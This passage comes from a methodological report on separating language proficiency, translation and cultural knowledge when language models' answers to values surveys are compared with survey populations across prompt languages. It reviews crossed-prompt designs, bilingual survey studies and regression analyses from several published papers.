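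The researchers also checked the statements for changes of meaning before looking at any answers, so that they could not single out items that had produced awkward results. They flagged ten of the 62. In the comparison of Spanish with English, these ten accounted for 17% of the total movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, roughly in line with their one-sixth share of the questionnaire. Removing them did not reverse any of the robust shifts.

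*Language Non-Invariance* therefore provides good evidence that faults in the official translations do not explain the whole pattern. Its main comparison changes the language and the questionnaire version together, and the additional translations don't fully separate the two. Its researchers do not present the remaining differences as a pure effect of language, or as proof that a model holds different political beliefs in different languages. The experiment also can't show how well the models understood Spanish and French. DeepL and human translators both handle these languages well, so the reassuring correlations may not carry over to Hausa or Shona.

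### Keeping only the closest translations

Researchers can also drop questions that may have translated badly and see whether the findings change. Won and Hu did this in their study of interpersonal advice, published in August 2026. They kept a question in a given language only if the average similarity of its back-translations was at least 0.95. This left 4,015 of 7,200 question-language pairs, or 56%. The share ranged from 23% in Japanese to 77% in Spanish.

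The study's main results held after filtering. It compared two ways of getting advice from eight models. In one, the model answered the translated question in the target language and then translated its answer into English. In the other, it answered the English question in English while playing a native speaker of that language. On five measures of style, such as directness and formality, 59 of 60 differences between the two methods kept their direction after filtering. So did all 96 differences in practical guidance and 131 of 144 differences in vocabulary. Most of the differences that reversed were close to zero.

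This test has limited bearing on alignment scores because it compares answers given in a language with answers given as an imagined speaker of that language. It does not test whether a gap between English and local-language prompts remains after filtering. Filtering can also introduce bias. If a researcher pooled the remaining pairs, Spanish would count for more than three times as much as Japanese. Won and Hu avoided this by making each comparison within a language. But the remaining Japanese questions may still be unusually simple, which would also make them easier for a model with weak Japanese.

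Another condition in their experiment is more directly relevant to the gap between English and other languages. The researchers translated the questions back into English and asked the models to recommend confrontation, redirection (a less direct way of addressing the problem) or disengagement. Any meaning lost in the translation into Korean or Arabic should usually still be missing, but the models were reading English again.

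| Question put to the model | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, after translation there and back | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Target language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Translating the questions into another language and back slightly raised the share of confrontational advice, whereas asking them in the target language lowered it by more than five points. Lost content is therefore unlikely to explain most of that drop. The control isn't perfect, because the second translation can repair a mistake or add one, but it keeps every question. A researcher comparing prompt languages can run it on a values questionnaire in an afternoon, without knowing the target language.

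### When the same people answer in two languages

Even a faultless translation may produce different answers from the original. Survey researchers have investigated this by giving bilingual people the same questionnaire in two languages, which removes differences between populations.

Such a comparison first requires measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in both languages. Behr, Braun and Dorer (2016), in *Measurement instruments in international surveys*, distinguish work that secures comparability before the interviews, such as pretests, from tests that use the collected data. Tests of invariance belong to the second kind. They usually rest on a simple model of each answer:

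answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

For example, researchers measure trust in institutions with several questions about parliament, political parties and the police. A question's loading is how strongly its answer responds to a change in trust, and its intercept is the answer's starting level. If the word for "trust" is weaker in Turkish than in Dutch, people with the same attitude may answer a point higher in Turkish, which would make the intercepts differ.

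Researchers test invariance in stages. They check that the same questions group together in both languages, then that the loadings are equal, and finally that the intercepts are also equal. With equal loadings, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to one another, but to compare averages they also need equal intercepts. *Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research* (Zavala-Rojas, 2018) points out that many studies of bilingual people have compared averages without these tests.

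These tests are awkward to apply to language models because they need many respondents who differ in the attitude being measured. A single model is closer to one respondent, even if a researcher samples its answers many times. *Language Non-Invariance* takes the more practical approach of checking whether conclusions change with the language or wording, without attempting a full test. That is probably the best option for a study of five models.

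Zavala-Rojas had 255 bilingual immigrants and children of immigrants in the Netherlands answer political questions in Dutch. After an unrelated questionnaire, they answered the same questions in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish. The questions passed all three stages of the invariance test. She then correlated each attitude measured in Dutch with the same attitude measured in the other language, correcting for random error in individual answers. If language made no difference, the correlations would be 1.

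| Attitude | Correlation between languages |
|---|---|
| Trust in institutions | 0.78 |
| Need for change in institutions | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction with politics and the economy | 0.79 |
| Need for change in politics and the economy | 0.71 |

The average answers hardly differed between the two languages. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction was 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the second language, and the perceived need for change in politics and the economy was 6.98 and 6.81, respectively. Individuals' answers differed in both directions, and these differences largely cancelled out.

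Zavala-Rojas attributes the low correlations to cultural frame switching, in which a language brings to mind the values and associations of the culture where a person uses it. Her design can't rule out that some of the change came from repetition, because everyone answered in Dutch first and no comparison group answered in Dutch twice. Language skill is another possible confound, since the Arabic speakers rated their reading at 7.0 out of 10 in Dutch and 8.2 in Arabic.

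Experiments that assign the language at random avoid the problem of order. In the United States, such experiments with bilingual Latinos have found that some political questions work differently in English and Spanish. Some of these questions have very little text, so poor translation is unlikely to explain their differences. Rhee and Yang randomly assigned Kenyans to take a survey in English or Swahili. They propose that a language can both bring political knowledge to mind and change which answers seem socially acceptable.

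According to Zavala-Rojas's review, earlier studies consistently found that language affected answers about cultural values and personal identity, but studies of physical and mental health did not. Most of the research involved Chinese and English or Spanish and English, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other languages. Even so, researchers have the most reason to expect language effects in values questionnaires.

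A model learns from text by people whose answers depend partly on the language they are using. Even with perfect command of Dutch and Turkish, it may therefore answer differently in the two, so a researcher shouldn't attribute every remaining gap to poor proficiency. A slightly higher alignment score in the local language may even be appropriate, because the survey respondents also answered in it. But in the Dutch study, bilingual respondents' average answers shifted by less than 0.3 points on an 11-point scale, so if a model's average shifts by two points, the researcher should look for another cause.

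## Varying the prompt language and the country separately

A crossed design combines every prompt language with every country, so one can change while the other stays fixed. The smallest useful version has four prompts for a single country. Two are in English and two are in the local language, and one prompt in each language names the country.

### Four prompts about one country

*LLMs and Cultural Values* reports enough results to cover every condition in this design for Iran. Ten models answered 23 World Values Survey questions, and the figures below are the average correlations between their answers and those of Iranians. Every prompt asked the model to reply from the perspective of either "a human" or an Iranian person.

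| | Iran not named | Iran named |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Farsi prompt | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Each comparison between two cells changes something different.

| Comparison | Change | What can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Name Iran, in English | +0.27 | Cultural knowledge that the model can reach in English |
| Name Iran, in Farsi | +0.10 | Whatever the name adds to the hint that Farsi already gives |
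| Switch to Farsi, without naming Iran | +0.15 | The language cue, knowledge tied to Farsi, proficiency in Farsi, the translation |
| Switch to Farsi, while naming Iran | −0.02 | The same factors, with the language cue now largely redundant |

Models represent Iranians better in Farsi only when the prompt doesn't name Iran, so testing only such prompts would wrongly suggest that Farsi helps in general. The gap between the two language effects, 0.17, is a rough estimate of how much the language cue contributes when nothing else identifies the country. This estimate assumes that naming Iran provides all the information the language cue does, and that weak Farsi does the same damage whether or not the prompt names Iran.

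Weak comprehension of Farsi could lower the score while knowledge from Farsi texts raises it by nearly as much, so the −0.02 doesn't mean that the models' Farsi is good. The crossed design removes most of the language cue, but it doesn't separate the effects of proficiency, knowledge tied to the language, and translation.

Missing answers can also distort the comparison. When the prompt didn't mention Iran, GPT-4 gave a valid reply to 36% of the Farsi prompts and 91% of the English ones. All four cells therefore need valid answers to the same questions.

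An English prompt that names no country is not a neutral baseline either. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate everyday behaviour without saying where it took place, then compared the ratings with those the same models gave for 90 named societies. The closest match was the United States for three models and Australia for Claude Opus 4.6, whose second closest was the United States. Naming the United States in an English prompt will therefore tend to change the answers little, however much the model knows about Americans, while naming Iran moves them away from an American default.

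Larger versions of the design add more countries or languages. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) crosses English and Chinese prompts with instructions to answer as an American, as a Chinese person, or without a specified culture. Mismatched combinations, such as a Chinese prompt about Americans, can show whether the language shifts answers towards the wrong country. Sukiennik and colleagues asked about each country in its main language, in English and in Chinese. The third language is a useful control because if answers about Brazil improve as much in Chinese as in Portuguese, the improvement probably doesn't come from Portuguese hinting at Brazil or from knowledge in Portuguese texts.

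### Asking in English about a named country

The English prompt that names the country separates cultural knowledge from language proficiency better than the other three prompts. It doesn't require the model to understand the local language, and English is usually the language a model handles best. If the model predicts Iranian opinion well in English but badly in Farsi, it has the knowledge, and something about the Farsi prompt keeps it from using that knowledge. If it also predicts badly in English, weak Farsi can't be the whole explanation.

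*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) uses only English prompts. It reports that the values expressed by five models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that simple changes to the prompt let models reproduce meaningful cultural differences. It cautions that these results may depend on the use of English.

That caution matters because a model may recall some knowledge more easily when prompted in the local language. A high score on English prompts is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

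English text about a country also includes a lot of writing by outsiders, and models can repeat their stereotypes. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer as a Dutch person and describe an ideal job, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama-3.1-70B, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". A stereotype can even raise a model's alignment score if it shifts the answers toward the national average.

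The English prompt also departs from the wording that respondents saw, and it can't show what a Farsi speaker will get from the model.

### Egypt and the United States in 2024

The Egyptian example at the start of the report comes from an early crossed design. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose 303 respondents from Egypt and matched each with an American of the same sex, age group, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered 30 questions in the role of each person, in English and in Arabic. Every role included a region, such as Cairo, so the prompts always indicated the country. For each pair, the researchers left out any question that both people had answered the same way.

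| Model | Egypt, English | Egypt, Arabic | US, English | US, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 |
| AceGPT-13B-Chat | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 |

Scores are out of 100, with partial credit for near misses. Prompting in Arabic instead of English raised the Egyptian score for every model except LLaMA-2, whose score fell by 3.28 points. AlKhamissi and colleagues favour the explanation that LLaMA-2 lacks knowledge of Egyptian culture. That could explain why its score didn't rise, but it doesn't readily explain the fall, because switching languages shouldn't have removed whatever knowledge of Egyptians the model had.

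Poor Arabic would explain the loss. A model that only partly understands the role and the question may give its usual answers, which are closer to American ones. Because the matched Egyptian and American answered all the remaining questions differently, this would lower the score for Egypt more than the score for the United States. LLaMA-2's score for the United States did fall less than its score for Egypt when the prompts switched to Arabic, dropping 1.61 points.

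The numbers don't rule out missing knowledge, though. When only exact matches count, LLaMA-2 scored 25.61 for Egypt in English, while AceGPT and mT0-XXL both scored almost 29. LLaMA-2's knowledge of Egypt may therefore have been weaker than its partial-credit score suggests. The differences are also small, and mT0-XXL scored 4.55 points higher on Americans in Arabic than in English, which neither local knowledge nor a language cue would predict. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training one model on many languages. Whatever the reason, a three-point shift in this experiment may have little to do with culture.

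AceGPT is LLaMA-2 with further training on Arabic and English text. In Arabic, its Egyptian score was 4.82 points higher than LLaMA-2's. The extra training could have both improved its Arabic and taught it about Arab societies, so the gain doesn't show which of the two LLaMA-2 lacked.

The other scores only partly separate knowledge of Egypt from better Arabic. Knowledge of Egypt that carried over into English should have raised the Egyptian score in English, but that score fell by 1.80 points with partial credit and rose by 3.22 on exact matches. Better Arabic alone should have raised the American score in Arabic, but it fell by 11.17 points. The training evidently changed which answers the model preferred, in addition to any improvement in its Arabic. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of LLaMA-2 on Arabic text with little about Arab life, such as translated science textbooks, and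 another on English text about Egypt.

### Eleven countries, with and without the name

*LLMs and Cultural Values*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, covers many more countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 items from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire. They asked each version of each question 12 times and collected 332,640 responses between November 2024 and April 2025. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated parts of the prompts. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer current.

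The researchers did not plan an English condition without a country, but the United States was one of the 11 countries, and the US prompt that didn't name the country was in English. The answers to that prompt can be compared with every population, which gives all four combinations of prompt language and whether the country was named for the other ten countries.

| Country | English, not named | Local, not named | English, named | Local, named |
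|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Brazil | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Iran | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
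| Average | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On average, naming the country in English raised the correlation by 0.17, while switching to the local language without naming the country raised it by 0.09. When the prompt already named the country, switching to the local language added only 0.02. This effect varied by country, with gains of 0.10 to 0.13 for China, Turkey and India, and losses of 0.07 for Egypt and Russia. The models probably read Russian better than Hindi, so these results don't fit a simple account in which the local language hurts wherever proficiency is low. Hindi prompts may bring out knowledge that English ones miss, or the wording of the translations may matter more than it seems.

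For the World Values Survey questions, changing only the prompt language made answers vary across countries almost as much as naming different countries in an English prompt. For Hofstede's questions, changing the language made them vary more than naming countries did. But much of the variation caused by language had little to do with how the populations actually differ.

The favourable result for local-language prompts also depends on what the researcher correlates. The table above compares answers across questions within one country. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also took one question at a time and checked whether a model's answers rose and fell across the 11 countries as people's did.

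| Correlation | Local, not named | Local, named | English, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across questions, within a country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Across countries, World Values Survey questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across countries, Hofstede's dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

English prompts do clearly better in the comparisons across countries. A likely reason is that with local-language prompts, the language changes along with the country. If the Turkish wording raises a model's numerical answers, Turkey will look different from Germany even if the model represents Turks and Germans as having the same values. Within one country, such a constant shift leaves the correlation unchanged. English prompts avoid the problem because they use the same wording for all countries. The gap between 0.53 and 0.28 is therefore weak evidence that models have less information about a country when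 prompted in its own language.

With both kinds of prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in a few countries. Averaged over all the English prompts that named a country, the answers correlated at 0.60 or more with those of people in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and at 0.39 or less with those of people in the other countries. When an English prompt asked for an Indian's perspective, the answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. Weak Hindi can't have caused that mismatch, because the prompt contained no Hindi.

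Egypt is the main exception. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe the prompts for Egypt as asking for an Arab perspective. In English, these prompts moved the models' answers away from the countries they usually matched best, but the answers then matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians (0.48). Egypt's survey omitted four of the 23 questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the models may have been drawing on a general picture of religious, socially conservative countries. A better match after naming a country therefore doesn't show that a model can tell that country from its neighbours.

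### Ninety societies and a four-by-four crossing

Eriksson and colleagues tested this ability directly in September 2026. Their benchmark was the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as singing or arguing, were in each of 10 situations. The scale ran from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating for each of the 150 combinations in every society, five times each.

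Within a society, the models' estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87. Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the particular society, since some behaviour is acceptable in most societies and some is frowned on in most. When Eriksson and colleagues compared societies on one combination at a time, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in both sets of ratings. A model can therefore get a high alignment score within one country even if it barely distinguishes that country from others.

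The models did better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in conduct they consider vulgar. The survey samples were mostly students, but telling GPT-5 to predict students' answers only raised its correlation with students' ratings from 0.28 to 0.30.

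Besides the correlation, the researchers measured how far apart the models placed the societies. They divided the spread of the models' estimates by the spread of people's average ratings, and called this ratio "compression". A ratio of 1 means the model's differences are as large as the real ones, and the shortfall is the amount by which the ratio falls below 1. With English prompts, the ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49.

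They then repeated the task in the local survey language for 16 societies and 30 of the combinations.

| Model | Correlation, English | Correlation, local | Spread ratio, English | Spread ratio, local | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.235 | 0.330 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.145 | 0.268 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.304 | 0.427 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 22% |

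Local-language prompts doubled the size of the differences Claude predicted between societies, but its correlation with the survey rose by only 0.04. The spread alone is therefore a poor guide to how well the predictions match the survey. As in the study by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, each society's prompt had its own wording, except that Algeria and Saudi Arabia shared one, so some of the added spread could come from the languages themselves.

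Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, each in all four countries' languages. They could then compare the results of using English for every society, each society's own language, or one other language for all four. If that shared language is Turkish, for example, any general effect of Turkish on the ratings applies equally to all four societies, so it can't create differences between them.

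They also measured whether the model predicted the direction of the differences between societies correctly. For each combination of behaviour and situation, they calculated how far each society deviated from the four-society average, both in the model's estimates and in the survey, and fitted a line relating the two. A slope of 1 would mean that the model recovered the surveyed differences in full. Changes below are relative to English prompts.

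| Model | Spread ratio, own languages | Spread ratio, one other language for all | Slope, own languages (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 (0.08) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | 0.00 | +0.16 (0.16) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | +0.23 | 0.00 (0.11) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.22 | +0.09 | +0.05 (0.05) |

GPT-5.4 spread the societies further apart only when the prompts for each were in a different language. Either the matching language brought out real knowledge of each society, or the four languages shifted the model's ratings by different amounts. With Claude, more than half of the additional spread remained when all four societies shared a language, so differences in wording can't explain all of it. But the slope didn't improve, which means the larger differences were no more accurate.

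Eriksson and colleagues describe the added variation as better aligned with the survey in two of the four models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Even this may be generous, because both gains are only as large as their standard errors and could easily have arisen by chance. With four societies and 28 combinations, the experiment is too small to show whether local languages made the predictions more accurate.

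### Countries that share a language

Comparing two countries that share a language is a simpler test. The survey used one Arabic questionnaire in both Algeria and Saudi Arabia. A researcher can ask a model about each country in identical Arabic, changing only the country's name, and subtract one set of answers from the other. A mistranslated question affects both sets equally, as does a tendency to choose high numbers in Arabic, so both cancel out without any adjustment for language proficiency.

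None of the four models recovered the surveyed difference between Algerians and Saudis. Eriksson and colleagues related the models' predicted differences to the surveyed ones, where full recovery would give a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic prompts and from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts.

The English result is needed to interpret the Arabic one. A model with very weak Arabic might fail to process the country's name and give the same answers for both countries, and subtraction can't correct for that. But the models also failed in English, where they had no such difficulty, so weak Arabic isn't enough to explain the failure. The models either lacked knowledge of how the two societies differ or didn't use it when asked.

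The same procedure works for other pairs. For each question, the researcher subtracts one country's survey average from the other's, does the same with the model's answers, and checks whether the two sets of differences are positively correlated. The researcher should run the test in both English and the shared language.

| Difference recovered in English | Difference recovered in the shared language | Likely explanation |
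|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model can tell the countries apart, so a poor score for either may come from translation or the use of the scale |
| Yes | No | Weak proficiency or a translation that obscures the question |
| No | Yes | Cultural knowledge that the model reaches mainly in the shared language |
| No | No | Missing knowledge, or knowledge that neither prompt brings out |

A failure is informative only if the two populations really differ. Neighbours that share a language often have similar values, and Libovický's distance between Americans and Britons is also small. If most of the surveyed difference is sampling error, even a perfect model will get a low slope. The researcher should therefore choose a pair with large surveyed differences and split each country's respondents into random halves to check whether the differences appear in both. The Algerian and Saudi averages come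 from convenience samples, and the Saudi survey had no questions about kissing, the behaviour on which GPT-5 distinguished societies best. One pair is also a narrow basis for conclusions about what models know of the Arab world.

Researchers should also check the questionnaires. Brazil and Portugal may use different official translations, in which case the researcher should give the model the same version for both countries. The wording can also suggest one country in a pair more than the other. Mexican spellings or idioms would suggest Mexico even in a question about Argentina, though Modern Standard Arabic probably does little to suggest either Algeria or Saudi Arabia.

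Existing data may allow more of these tests. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic, and the World Values Survey covers many Spanish-speaking countries. Repeating the analysis on pairs of countries that share a language would take little work and would show whether the failure on Algeria and Saudi Arabia is typical.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

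Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may be in a different language from the question. A model given a prompt in Chinese can therefore have trouble both when it reads the question and when it works out a reply.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. They used 847 moral dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test, and translated each set into the other language. Nine models judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Each model saw every dilemma in both languages, with instructions to reason in English or in Chinese, so the input and reasoning languages differed in half of the conditions.

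Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the models' verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. The ratio was still roughly two to one when the researchers repeated the experiment with Google Translate. In one example, wealthy parents refuse to help their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The verdict on the parents changed with the language of the reasoning, whichever language the story was in.

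An ordinary comparison of English and Chinese prompts would have combined these effects, since it usually changes the language of the question and the language the model reasons in together. The two effects call for different fixes. If a model misreads Chinese questions, translating them into English should help. If it reads them correctly but reaches different judgments when it reasons in Chinese, a developer could tell it to reason in English. Its judgments may then reflect Chinese values less, which could be a drawback for Chinese users.

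The 7.2 points shouldn't be taken as a pure effect of language, because one of the instructions told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which also suggests a cultural role. Li and colleagues ran a separate control for persona effects, but a researcher who borrows the design would do better to specify the language without mentioning a native speaker. They could control only the reasoning that the models wrote out, and they had to leave out Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini because neither would reason in Chinese. They measured how much the moral verdicts changed, not which combination of languages comes closer to what Chinese people think.

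The design is easy to adapt to a values survey. Suppose a model matches Egyptians poorly when it reads and reasons in Arabic. The researcher keeps the Arabic question, names Egypt, and asks the model to reason in English. If the score recovers, the model could read the question and the problem arose while it was reasoning in Arabic. If the score rises only when the question is also in English, the Arabic text or the model's reading of it is the more likely cause. The researcher has to check that the model reasoned in the requested language and count any discarded replies by condition.

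Reasoning may also help explain the uneven results of Eriksson and colleagues. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before every answer, and local-language prompts removed only 23% and 22% of their shortfall in spread. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, the prompts removed 53% and 69%. Perhaps the reasoning models did much of their reasoning in the same language whatever the prompt language, which would have weakened the effect of changing it. The four models differ in too many other ways to establish this, but a study that records the language of the reasoning could test it.

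## Adjusting for measured language proficiency

Crossed prompts can show that a model does worse in Farsi than in English, but they don't measure how good its Farsi is. A researcher with scores for several models or languages can measure proficiency separately and add it to a regression as a covariate. The regression then estimates how the alignment scores would compare if proficiency were equal. How meaningful the estimate is depends on how the researcher measured proficiency and what else varies with it.

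### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it stands for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in the language | How well a particular model performs tasks in it | Tests differ between languages and may require local knowledge |
| Share of web text | How much text was available for training | Identical for every model, and tied to a country's wealth |
| Number of speakers | How many people use the language | A weak guide to how much they write online |
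| Resource class | A rough ranking by available data | Groups very different languages together |

Only a benchmark score measures the model itself. Kazemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a machine-translated test of general knowledge. The model scored 85.5% in English, 83.7% in German, 80.9% in Latvian, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. The questions were the same in every language, so the scores are comparable apart from translation errors. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and researchers need scores for the exact model they are testing.

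Proficiency scores aren't comparable across languages when each language has its own tests. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) measured proficiency with three or four benchmarks per language. The averages below are calculated from the results for six models listed in an earlier version of the paper.

| Model | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
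| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.8 | 66.6 | 59.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.6 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 37.0 | 29.6 | 39.6 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 62.4 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 68.8 | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.8 |

These averages can be used to rank models within a language, but not to tell which language a model handles best, because the tests differ between languages. In the first row, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a better average in Danish and Portuguese than in English, but the English tests include mathematics and programming, which are hard in any language.

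Even within a language, how models rank depends on the test. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo at judging whether Dutch sentences are grammatical (56.3 against 59.0) but far higher on a Dutch test of general knowledge (73.1 against 42.3). The Danish set includes a quiz on idioms, and the Portuguese set includes the Brazilian bar exam. A model can fail these because it lacks much knowledge of Denmark or Brazil, so a regression that controls for such scores also controls for part of the cultural knowledge under study.

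The other three measures describe the language. According to figures that Kazemi and colleagues collected, Hindi has about 26 times as many native speakers as Greek but less than a tenth of Greek's share of websites. They classify a language as low-resource if it accounts for under 0.1% of web content, which puts Hindi, at 0.04%, in the same class as Shona, at 0.0001%.

### Imagined respondents in four languages

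Rystrøm and colleagues tested nine models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The models were three versions of Google's Gemma 2, three versions of OLMo 2 from the research institute AI2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine that a researcher had interviewed ten people about a topic such as abortion, and to summarize those people's opinions. The prompts didn't name a country, so the language was the only hint about whose opinions to imagine.

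Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, labelled each opinion as for, against or neither. Each topic's score was the share in favour among the imagined people who took a side, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8. The alignment score was the rank correlation between these shares and the shares of real people in favour in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The researchers checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 91% of them.

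They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in words is:

alignment = model's starting level + *a* × self-consistency + *b* × benchmark average + error

- The starting level is a separate intercept for each model. It allows for the fact that scores from one model tend to resemble each other. The regression treats the nine intercepts as draws from a normal distribution, which makes them "random effects".
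- Self-consistency is the rank correlation between a model's repeated responses on the same topics, corrected for labelling errors. Its slope, *a*, can differ between languages.
- The benchmark average measures proficiency. Its slope, *b*, can differ for every combination of model family and language, which gives twelve slopes in all.
- The error is whatever variation in alignment the other terms leave unexplained.

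The slopes for the benchmark average are the main result.

| Model family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| OpenAI | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 | −0.30 |

All four Gemma slopes are statistically significant. If the benchmark average runs from 0 to 1, the OLMo slope for Danish means that a model scoring ten percentage points higher on the benchmarks would have an alignment correlation 0.044 higher. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that better language capability doesn't guarantee better cultural alignment. They suggest there may be a threshold below which language skill helps models follow the instructions, and above which other influences, such as the preferences of developers and annotators, matter more.

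The conclusion is reasonable, but the individual slopes are weak evidence because each is based on only three models. Two of the three OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, have almost the same benchmark average in three of the four languages. The OpenAI slopes therefore mainly compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with its successors, and they include the effects of everything else that OpenAI changed between them.

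The published equation also has an intercept for each model but none for each language. Suppose that alignment is 0.20 higher in Danish than in Portuguese for a reason unrelated to proficiency, and that a model's benchmark average is 0.70 in both. Unless self-consistency absorbs the difference, the Danish slope has to be about 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 steeper than the Portuguese one. The actual results look similar, with the Danish and Dutch slopes exceeding the English and Portuguese ones by an average of 0.33 for OLMo and 0.32 for OpenAI. A regression with an intercept for each language would show how much of this difference in slopes remains.

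### A result that reversed between versions

The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of people in countries where the prompt language is native. For English, this meant comparing the United States with other English-speaking countries, such as Kenya and the United Kingdom. In the final version, all nine models leaned towards the United States in English and Portuguese, one did in Danish, and none did in Dutch. In the earlier version, the results for Dutch and Portuguese were nearly the opposite.

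| Language | OpenAI slope, earlier version | OpenAI slope, final version | Models leaning towards the US, earlier | Models leaning towards the US, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.05 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| English | 0.11 | −0.24 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 | −0.30 | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

Between the versions, Rystrøm and colleagues added the OLMo models, replaced the labelling model and described a more detailed coding of the survey answers. Adding OLMo can't explain why the result for the original six models reversed in Portuguese. The new labels or the new coding probably caused the reversal, though neither version isolates the cause. The final version deserves more weight because it reports a check of the labels. Still, if processing the replies differently can reverse the finding for two of four languages, a researcher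 should rerun the analysis with a second labelling model before drawing conclusions about culture.

The comparison with Americans has an advantage over the slopes because it compares the same answers with two populations. Random errors caused by weak Danish therefore shrink both correlations by the same factor and don't change which one is higher. Systematic errors can still favour one population, for example if a model falls back on common English answers.

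Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that Danish and Dutch text each mostly reflect one country, which helps a model match that country's values. The results may also reflect which populations are already close to a model's usual answers. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's experiment, answers to English prompts that named no country correlated at 0.81 with Dutch people's answers and at 0.35 with Brazilians' answers. A model could therefore match Dutch people's values well when prompted in Dutch without having learned much from Dutch text.

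### What controlling for self-consistency removes

In the earlier version of the paper, the slope for self-consistency was 0.62, and the abstract called it a stronger predictor of alignment than multilingual capability. The final version gives slopes between 0.405 and 0.723 and still describes the effect as strong by comparison, but no longer in the abstract. The OLMo slope for benchmark scores in Danish, 0.44, falls inside that range. Slopes are also a poor measure of relative strength unless both predictors vary by similar amounts across the models.

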